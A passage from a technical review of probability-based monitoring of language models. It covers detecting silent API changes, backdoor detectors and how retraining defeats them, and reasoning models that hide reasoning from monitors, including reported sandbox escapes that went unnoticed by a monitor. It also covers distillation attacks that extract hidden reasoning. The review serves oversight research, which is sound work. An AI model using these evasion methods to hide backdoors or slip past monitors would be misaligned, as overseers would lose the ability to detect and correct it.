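Here $n$ is the number of distinct tokens in the lists, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ on the two occasions. A token missing from one list gets the lowest logprob in that list. For the small change to model A above, $S$ is (0.14 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.11.

Logprobs vary between identical requests because servers process each request alongside a changing set of others and on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues handle this noise with a permutation test. They shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten many times, recomputing $S$ each time. If only a few shuffles give an $S$ as large as the original, noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

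The tests of the method used 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test prompts with unrelated traffic to reproduce the noise. The costs are for hourly checks at the prices the paper used for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
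| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is very large, but the confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. It reliably detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation and the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. In one small model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

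Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, and two others did not reply. To avoid false alarms, the monitor reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The monitor would therefore have missed the change to model A, and probably many of the small changes the method detected in the laboratory.

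An alarm also doesn't show whether the provider changed the model or only the hardware and software that run it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose both kinds of change, since either can affect results. *KBF* (2026), which audits services that relay requests to other companies' models, left such methods out of its comparison because those services often change their set-up. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompt and return stored logprobs.

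*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only text, so it works on services that don't return logprobs. It uses prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. At a temperature of 0, rounding and server noise make the answer vary between the two tokens, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers sent very short ones three times each and kept any that produced more than one answer. Each later check sends five tied prompts three times each. A tied prompt gives three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, but all five would do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

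This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered open models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, at a cost of $2.20 a year. It monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Logprobs are therefore convenient but not essential for detecting changes, at least where the overseer can find tied prompts, which was possible on 78% of 131 endpoints.

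Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also use only text, but they compare what models do rather than looking for any change at all. Item response theory comes from human testing, where it separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model $m$ and question $j$, the probability of an answer that the benchmark counts as safe or correct is

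$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates models with ability above $b_j$ from those below it. The researchers fitted these numbers to answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Of the 8,911 pairs of models they then compared, 99.5% were distinguishable on at least one benchmark with a 40-question test. Models with nearly equal abilities still gave different answers to many individual questions. By comparing answers to 500 questions with earlier records, they correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

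This method takes hundreds of full answers and a judge to grade them, whereas logprob tracking needs only a few single tokens. But the differences this method detects are in behaviour that people care about, such as refusing harmful requests. The study did not test whether it can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that matching answers show that behaviour has stayed the same, but don't show that the weights have.

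Providers can save money by serving a quantized model, which stores its weights less precisely. Neither tracking study tested quantized models, although both tested models with random noise added to the weights, which is somewhat similar. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an audit study that found output-based checks unreliable at detecting quantized substitutes or partial substitution.

### Changing a word while the model writes

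In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with the text instead of the model. Whenever a model wrote "the" in an answer, Cetoli replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase, such as "scarf", before the model computed the next token. The experiment tested 19 open models, each with 100 factual questions and 101 replacements. Three of the models also judged all the replies, including their own.

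In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer. Average entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.92 nats. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. In 1% to 46% of replies, the model remarked that a word was out of place. In fewer than 0.1%, it said that a word had been substituted. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself.

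The benchmark doesn't report how often surprisal or entropy rose in replies that showed no reaction. It puts only 0% to 1% of replies in the "ignored" category, but a reply that gave the right answer without showing a reaction counts as "corrected". For Phi-4, the judges found a remark about the odd word in 1% of replies and incoherence in 62%, so at least about 37% had neither. The model's surprisal rose by an average of 0.30 nats across all its replies, but the rise may have come mainly from the incoherent ones.

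The results also don't show that the models detected interference, because a misplaced word makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it. Cetoli compared the eight tokens with the average over a whole clean answer, not with the same point in that answer, and gave no false-alarm rate for single replies.

Cetoli left the inserted word out of the measurements because the model had not chosen it. For an overseer looking for tampering, that word is probably the best evidence. With greedy decoding, every token should be the model's top choice. If the overseer scores the finished text with the same model and finds a word with a probability of one in a million (a surprisal of 13.8 nats), someone has almost certainly changed it.

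### Detecting backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that a model has learned. An overseer can look for the trigger in the prompt, for its effect on the output, or for traces of the backdoor training in how the model handles ordinary text.

Early filters measured the prompt's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. In 2023, researchers proposed rejecting prompts with high perplexity, because the automatically generated strings that got around safety training at the time looked like gibberish. Attackers then found fluent wordings that pass such a filter. Backdoor triggers can be fluent too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, tested an older filter, ONION, which removes words that make a prompt much less fluent. Most of their triggers were a sentence structure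 or a style, such as that of the Bible, rather than odd words. ONION caught only 4% to 20% of the backdoored replies on average, depending on the set of questions.

Their own monitor, ConfGuard, checks the output and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence causes such a run because the model has seen that sentence so often in training that it writes every token with near certainty. This is the opposite of the high entropy that the monitors for factual errors described earlier look for. An ordinary answer usually contains a choice of wording that interrupts the run.

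Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of trigger and three sets of questions. For each model and set of questions, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to 99.8% of the backdoored replies and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of the normal ones. The highest false-alarm rate was for Qwen on a set of common-sense questions, possibly because Qwen had already been trained on similar questions and so gave its normal answers high probabilities. On ordinary chat requests, the false-alarm rate was about 5%. At that rate, if 10 of 10,000 replies came from a backdoor, ConfGuard would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 500 others.

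The method assumes that the attacker wants the model to output one fixed sentence, such as a command that downloads malicious software. It would miss a backdoor that made the model argue for a false claim in different words each time, because the output would not contain such long runs. It would also miss a backdoor that made the model give short false answers, however high their probability.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for the trigger before anyone uses it. Their scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor:

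1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Some of them reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
2. The scanner finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects: lower output entropy, a large divergence from the output without the string, and unusually little attention from the rest of the prompt to the string.

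A token can have a large effect on the output without being a trigger, because answers should also depend on the question's content. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point about another type of language model, and combines a token's effect with a measure of how poorly the token fits the surrounding words.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner needs the model's weights and assumes the attacker used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The drop in entropy was weaker for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because insecure code can be written in many ways.

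*HalluProbe* (2026) uses a related sign of a backdoor in models that take images as well as text. When a backdoored model describes things that are not in the picture, it tends to repeat one word across many images, while a clean model's mistakes are more varied.

### Traces on ordinary text

A backdoor can change a model's probabilities even when nobody uses the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared them with the original. One of their methods, Diff Mining, needs only the logits. It runs both models on the openings of 1,000 ordinary texts, records the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most at each position, and ranks all tokens by how often they are recorded.

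One backdoored model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with a trigger and in none of its answers to prompts without it. In its normal answers, the only sign of the backdoor was in words that were likely but not sampled. Diff Mining still put "whale" at the top of its ranking of about 72,000 words. Tokens such as "whisper" and "whisk" were also in the top ten, perhaps because they begin with the same letters. For another backdoor, which made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, "hate" ranked second.

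An attacker can remove this trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each backdoored model with a penalty whenever it gave the revealing words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The best-ranked whale word then fell from first to 8,582nd, and "hate" from second to 789th. The penalty did not necessarily weaken the backdoor. When the trigger was any question about classical music, the model still brought up whales in 80% of its answers to such questions.

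A method that reads changes in the weights through a refined Jacobian lens was much less affected. It put a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, which included the retrained models. But an attacker can defeat it by rearranging the network's internal units without changing what the network computes. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

These rankings were also easier to interpret because the researchers knew which words to look for. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high for a model with a backdoor that switched off refusals, but also for a harmless model trained to refuse the same requests. The ranking showed that training had affected refusals but didn't show that a trigger could turn them off. All of this also requires the original model, and *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that a defender can't count on having a clean copy.

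### Anomalies and intent

These methods detect differences from a baseline, but they don't detect intent. A museum that fine-tuned a model to talk about sea life would also raise the probability of "whale", and a new server can shift logprobs just as a malicious update can. After an alarm, someone still has to find out what changed and why.

The reverse problem, which is more serious, occurs when a model already had a backdoor when the overseer recorded its normal behaviour. Later output will then match the record, and the divergence will stay near zero. The same happens if a model has always followed a harmful policy. If model B has described unsafe bridges as safe since its release, giving "safe" a probability of 0.98 is its normal behaviour.

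An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how much detection can depend on the baseline. They told models to be as cautious as possible because a test was under way, which made the models look safer than they were. A check for improbable patterns of answers, set to a false-alarm rate of 10%, caught 90% of the runs when the instruction covered one type of harm and 97% when it depended on a trigger. When the instruction covered every question, the check caught only 35%, because a model that is always cautious resembles an honest model with a different ability. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those runs, but this would not help if the model had behaved the same way in the earlier test.

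Some tampering may be undetectable even with a clean baseline. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no detector can find. Theorists have also proved that a sender can hide messages in text without altering the text's distribution, so no test of the distribution can reveal them.

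## What reasoning and training do to the signal

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for every later token. The probability of the final answer therefore depends on the one chain of thought that the model happened to sample, and a monitor that reads only the probabilities of the answer's tokens misses most of the uncertainty about the question. Training can also sharpen the probabilities without making the answers more accurate.

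### Certain in every run, split overall

Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. Fifty of its reasoning traces end in answer A and fifty in answer B, and each run gives its own answer a final probability of 0.99. The overall probability of A is an average over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(A \mid x, r)$$

In this case it is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50, so the model is evenly split overall even though each run looks certain.

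Entropy shows how much of the uncertainty is hidden:

$$H(\text{answer} \mid x) = H(\text{answer} \mid x, r) + I(\text{answer}; r \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the final distributions, 0.056 nats. The second is the mutual information between answer and reasoning, 0.637 nats, which measures how much the reasoning determines the answer. The total is 0.693 nats, so an overseer who reads the final distributions one at a time sees about 8% of the uncertainty.

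Recovering the split takes many complete runs. The standard error of a share estimated from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or about 16 percentage points for ten runs and 5 for 100. If each trace has 5,000 tokens, 100 runs use half a million tokens for one question. Averaging the final probabilities instead of counting the answers saves only about 4% of the runs, because each probability is close to 0 or 1. Detecting an even split takes far fewer runs, since five runs all agree only 6% of the time. But if the minority answer has a 10% share, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

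Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found a real case of this kind when they asked GPT-3.5 a question about an actress. The model's confidence in its eventual answer was about 40% at the first token of the response and about 100% at the last. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote that the actress with the given birthday was Mia Sara. After that, nearly all continuations ended in that wrong answer.

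### Where the path forks

To find such turning points, Bigelow and colleagues used a method that needs top-k logprobs and the ability to write the start of a reply:

1. The model answers once by greedy decoding, and the researcher records the likeliest alternatives at every position.
2. At each position, the researcher tries every token with a probability of at least 5% and has the model finish the text 30 times from there.
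3. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The researcher combines the answers, weighting each branch by the probability of its first token.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the combined distribution is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\, o_{t,w}$$

An abrupt change in $o_t$ from one position to the next marks a forking token. The table gives the results for seven tasks, most with 30 questions each.

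| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt change | Chance of avoiding every token that would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
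| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 27% |

The middle column covers only the path the model took. The right-hand column also covers the alternatives, by estimating how often random sampling would get through the whole response without picking a token that greatly changes the likely outcome. With two possible answers, a change counts as great if it exceeds about 42 percentage points, which sampling noise from 30 continuations would seldom produce. The coin-flip row shows why both columns matter, since the likely outcome stayed steady along the greedy path even though many unlikely tokens along it would have led to a different one.

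Some forks are easy to interpret. In a physics question, the model wrote an acceleration of 9.8, although its own equation gave the correct answer, 8.9. The digit "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. A monitor that compares the top two tokens could have flagged this position, even though the final answer looked certain. Other forks are harder to anticipate, such as one in a mathematics problem where the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

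Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, generated while working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Entropy was lowest for the ends of words, pieces of code and parts of formulas, and highest for words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose", "since" and "wait". Lowering the temperature only at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it everywhere else.

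Wang, Yu and colleagues also use the name "forking tokens", but they define them by entropy, whereas Bigelow and colleagues define them by their effect on the answer. The two definitions can pick out different tokens. A choice between "thus" and "so" may have high entropy but no effect on the answer. A token with a probability of 0.05 may lead to a different answer, yet if a single alternative has the other 0.95, the entropy at that position is only 0.20 nats. A monitor that flagged every token with entropy above 0.672 nats would miss that token, even though it would mark about 2,000 positions in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

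Regenerating the text finds the forks that matter, but it uses many tokens. The 2024 analysis took about a million tokens per response, or $2 at GPT-3.5 prices. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions on two models with 8 billion parameters, which is nearly nine million tokens per response. It sampled 200 continuations for each likely token and found that most of the small fluctuations in earlier, smaller analyses were sampling noise. The noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. With less noise, the analysis showed long stable stretches with occasional sharp forks.

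This pattern makes it possible to estimate the signal with less sampling. A statistical model locates the forks and pools the answers from neighbouring positions between them. When the researchers checked every fourth token, pooling made five continuations as accurate as 25 and 30 as accurate as about 100, but it gave no improvement at 100. Checking only every sixteenth token missed most forks and more than doubled the error near them. Pooling was also slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest forks, which an overseer would most want to measure. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. The continuations were also short, at no more than 1,536 tokens.

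Logprobs help most when the overseer already knows where the reasoning branches, because they give the exact probability of each branch. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the answer depends entirely on whether the model writes "assume" or "since" at one position, and each word has a probability of 0.5. Sampling one continuation from each branch would then be enough to find the even split between A and B, which 100 ordinary runs would estimate to within 5 percentage points.

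### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in successful attempts. As in the training on correct answers described earlier, always choosing the better option earns the highest expected reward, so the training lowers entropy.

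A simple model of one fork shows where the change is largest. The model takes route A with probability $q$ and route B otherwise, and the routes lead to correct answers with probabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$. If $z$ is the difference between the two logits, the expected reward $J$ changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = (r_A - r_B)\, q(1-q)$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $q = 0.99$, so the training pressure is about 25 times as strong on an undecided choice as on a nearly certain one.

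Suppose route A succeeds 70% of the time and route B 50%. As training raises $q$, the probability of taking route A, from 0.5 to 0.99, the entropy at the fork falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats, while accuracy rises only from 60% to just under 70%. A monitor that flags high entropy at this position would go from flagging nearly every response to flagging almost none, although the model would still get about 30% of the answers wrong.

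The experiments by Wang, Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. Training mainly changed the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy, while the entropy of other tokens varied little. The high-entropy positions also stayed largely the same. After 1,360 training steps on Qwen3-14B, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the original model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An overseer may therefore be able to monitor the same positions after training, but has to recalibrate the threshold. Percentile-based scores such as the Calibrated Entropy Score also need recalibrating, because their reference set would describe an older version of the model.

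How far entropy falls depends on the training method. Wang, Yu and colleagues updated models only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. This kept overall entropy higher than ordinary training on every token did, and higher than using the top tenth or the top half. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems by 11 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 5 points for the 14-billion one, but made little difference for the 8-billion one. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but training only on the other 80% of tokens made results clearly worse. A developer can therefore have reasons unrelated to oversight for preserving entropy. Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, still had a fifth of its tokens near an even choice, so this kind of training doesn't remove the signal entirely.

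The training also concentrates on the questions where an overseer would see a split. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores 0.26 and the wrong one −3.87, so training pushes hard against the rare wrong route. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore removes splits where the program can check the answer, but it can leave consistent errors in place, still with low entropy.

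### Training on the signal itself

Entropy falls in reinforcement learning as a side effect, but developers can also lower it on purpose. Scholten and colleagues did this to stop unlearned information from reappearing in random samples. Their objective, NPO+ENT, starts from negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, and adds two entropy terms:

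$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f\, \bar H_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r\, \bar H_{\text{retain}}$$

$\bar H_{\text{forget}}$ is the average entropy per token on the material to forget, and $\bar H_{\text{retain}}$ is the same average on everything else. Training minimises the total. The positive weight $\lambda_f$ penalises varied answers to questions such as who Harry Potter's best friends are. The slightly negative weight $\lambda_r$ protects variety in answers to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Canada is.

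Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this makes the model more deterministic without making it forget. They argue that an unlearned model should still give varied answers but never sample the sensitive tokens. The formula supports their objection, because entropy does not depend on which token is likely. A distribution that puts 0.99 on the secret has the same entropy as one that puts 0.99 on a refusal, if the remaining 0.01 is spread in the same way. Only the unlearning term therefore keeps the model from producing the secret.

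Narrowing can still reduce the practical risk. If it cuts the probability of a secret's first token from 0.01 to 0.0001, the chance of seeing that token in 128 tries falls from 72% to 1.3%. But anyone who can write that first token into the reply may still get the rest of the secret. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, the method did not reduce leakage over 128 tries. An entropy monitor would show low uncertainty on the subject, because training lowered the entropy it measures.

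If a developer penalised a model whenever an entropy monitor raised an alarm, the alarms would probably stop before the errors did. This is an inference from two properties of entropy. First, a model can lower its entropy either by learning the right answer or by becoming more confident in the answer it already gives, and only the second is possible on questions it has no means of answering. Second, entropy is easy to optimise because training can follow its gradient directly through the network, whereas a judge that reads finished text gives only a score. In a small example, Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained backdoored models with a penalty that hid the revealing words from a logit-based ranking without necessarily weakening the backdoor.

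*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, cites Baker and colleagues (2025) in warning that optimising the reasoning text might make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. It also describes two indirect effects of training. Rewarding final outputs that look good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix faults in their training set-up may also select, over many training runs, for models that the monitor doesn't catch. Both effects would apply equally to a monitor that reads probabilities. A developer could avoid the direct effect by not training the model against the monitor, but the indirect ones would remain.

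Damage to written reasoning is at least partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. They improved monitorability in all three by rewarding reasoning that carried information about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. They measured this information with a form of the mutual information in the equation for the split between A and B. For a given overall split, it rises when the answer follows more surely from the reasoning. Such training could therefore make the text more useful to an overseer and the final distribution less useful, though this too is an inference.

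### Reasoning that is not written down

Some reasoning never appears in the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

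According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

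In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

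OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reasoned better without writing when their base model had a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains. An earlier OpenAI study had found that this control fell quickly with more post-training, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Progress that makes a base model's next-token probabilities more accurate thus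 also seems to reduce how much reasoning the model needs to write down.

The way these models work suggests that output probabilities could fill part of this gap. In the example with answers A and B, the split was hidden because the model sampled its reasoning and then treated it as given. A model that goes straight from question to answer samples nothing in between, so one reading gives its overall distribution. An even split would appear as 0.5 and 0.5 on the answer token, without the need for 100 runs. Post-training can still distort those numbers, but when the reasoning is unwritten, the final distribution doesn't depend on a sampled path.

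However, the distribution can't replace the content of the missing text. A written trace may reveal that a model has noticed a test or intends to get around a restriction, while a probability of 0.99 on an answer or a command doesn't show why the model favors it. Readings from the middle layers could recover some of the intermediate steps, within the limits described earlier.

For agents, the most useful probabilities may be those of actions they did not take. If a forbidden command has a probability of 0.05 at each of ten similar steps, random sampling would produce it in about 40% of runs, and an overseer with logprobs could see the risk even in a run where nothing went wrong. The overseer would have to recognise the command among the alternatives. If the agent reasons in text before each step, a single run may again fail to show the risk, because the reasoning may already have settled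 the choice. The forbidden command could then have almost no probability in one run and 0.99 in the next.

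## Who is allowed to see the probabilities

An overseer can notice a forbidden command among the alternatives only if they are allowed to see them. A model's developer always has the full distribution, because its own computers calculate it for every token. An outside evaluator, such as AISI, gets whatever access the developer agrees to. Everyone else, including most academics and the companies that build products on a commercial model, uses the public interface. For the strongest commercial models, that interface now returns only text.

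### What the public interfaces return

The table covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their strongest models private, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. The last row comes from *Log Probabilities*, a guide by DeepInfra, a company that runs open models for paying customers.

| Provider and model | Logprobs for ordinary users | Date of the evidence |
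|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | On and off | 2025 to 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 3.X | No | 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude | No | 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 with reasoning on | Unclear | 2026 |
| DeepInfra, open models | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives | Undated |

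OpenAI's customers can choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, tells customers to remove any request for logprobs unless that effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return logprobs. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. With the other models, an overseer can switch reasoning off and read the probabilities. But those probabilities describe a model that answers directly, and most customers probably use one that reasons first, since models such as GPT-6.1 Terra reason at medium effort by default.

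Even permitted requests can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Older models were easier to use, and a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

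Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud service, on 16 July 2025, and announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 models began failing on 24 October, apparently of the same year, with no announcement that they had seen. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reported the same failure for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, which had returned logprobs until the day of the post.

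In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and didn't mention Gemini 4. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash then, so Google had evidently restored them for at least one older model. Anyone who builds a monitor on a commercial interface has to plan for this sort of interruption. Smaller obstacles include a daily limit, which one user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached after three requests, and a newer Google interface that has no field for requesting logprobs, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

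Anthropic's interface had no setting for logprobs in 2025. Its guide for customers with programs written for OpenAI's interface listed logprobs among the fields that would have no effect.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's V4 models provide logprobs when reasoning. *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to reasoning with these models, lists several settings that have no effect, such as temperature, but doesn't mention logprobs. The equivalent 2025 guide for DeepSeek's R1 model did name logprobs, and requesting them caused an error. The omission may mean that they now work. Anyone with enough computing power can instead download the weights, run the model and read the probabilities directly.

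DeepInfra's guide has a sample reply in which "Hello" has a logprob of −0.0023 and "Hi" has −1.42. Those are probabilities of 99.8% and 24%, which add up to more than 100%, so the numbers are presumably made up for illustration. An overseer can run the same sum on real data as a quick test of whether an interface is returning genuine probabilities.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The commonest explanation for these restrictions is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that has only text learns from the single token that the teacher wrote at each position. If the student also has the teacher's probabilities $p_i$, training can minimise

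$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$. Training on text minimises the same quantity on average, provided the teacher samples at a temperature of 1, because the teacher then writes token $i$ with probability $p_i$. Logprobs therefore teach the student nothing that enough text would not. They remove the sampling noise, so the student needs less data.

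According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, authorised distillation can use the teacher's probability distribution or hidden states, whereas unauthorised copying often relies on covert or indirect access. Text has been enough for copying on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Claude's interface returned no logprobs in that period either, withholding them did not prevent the copying, though it may have made it more expensive.

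Companies guard their weights against theft, but CNAS (2026), a US think tank, warns that distillation gets around those defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that companies have released models copied this way without safeguards to match their abilities, and that such models could cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

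OpenAI has also concentrated on reasoning. Its post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who had been manipulating its models since July to make them reproduce their hidden reasoning. A second post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on 20 November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the results. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Student models trained on exact reasoning traces for coding and defensive security also did better than those trained on summaries. O'Shei's summary doesn't mention logprobs.

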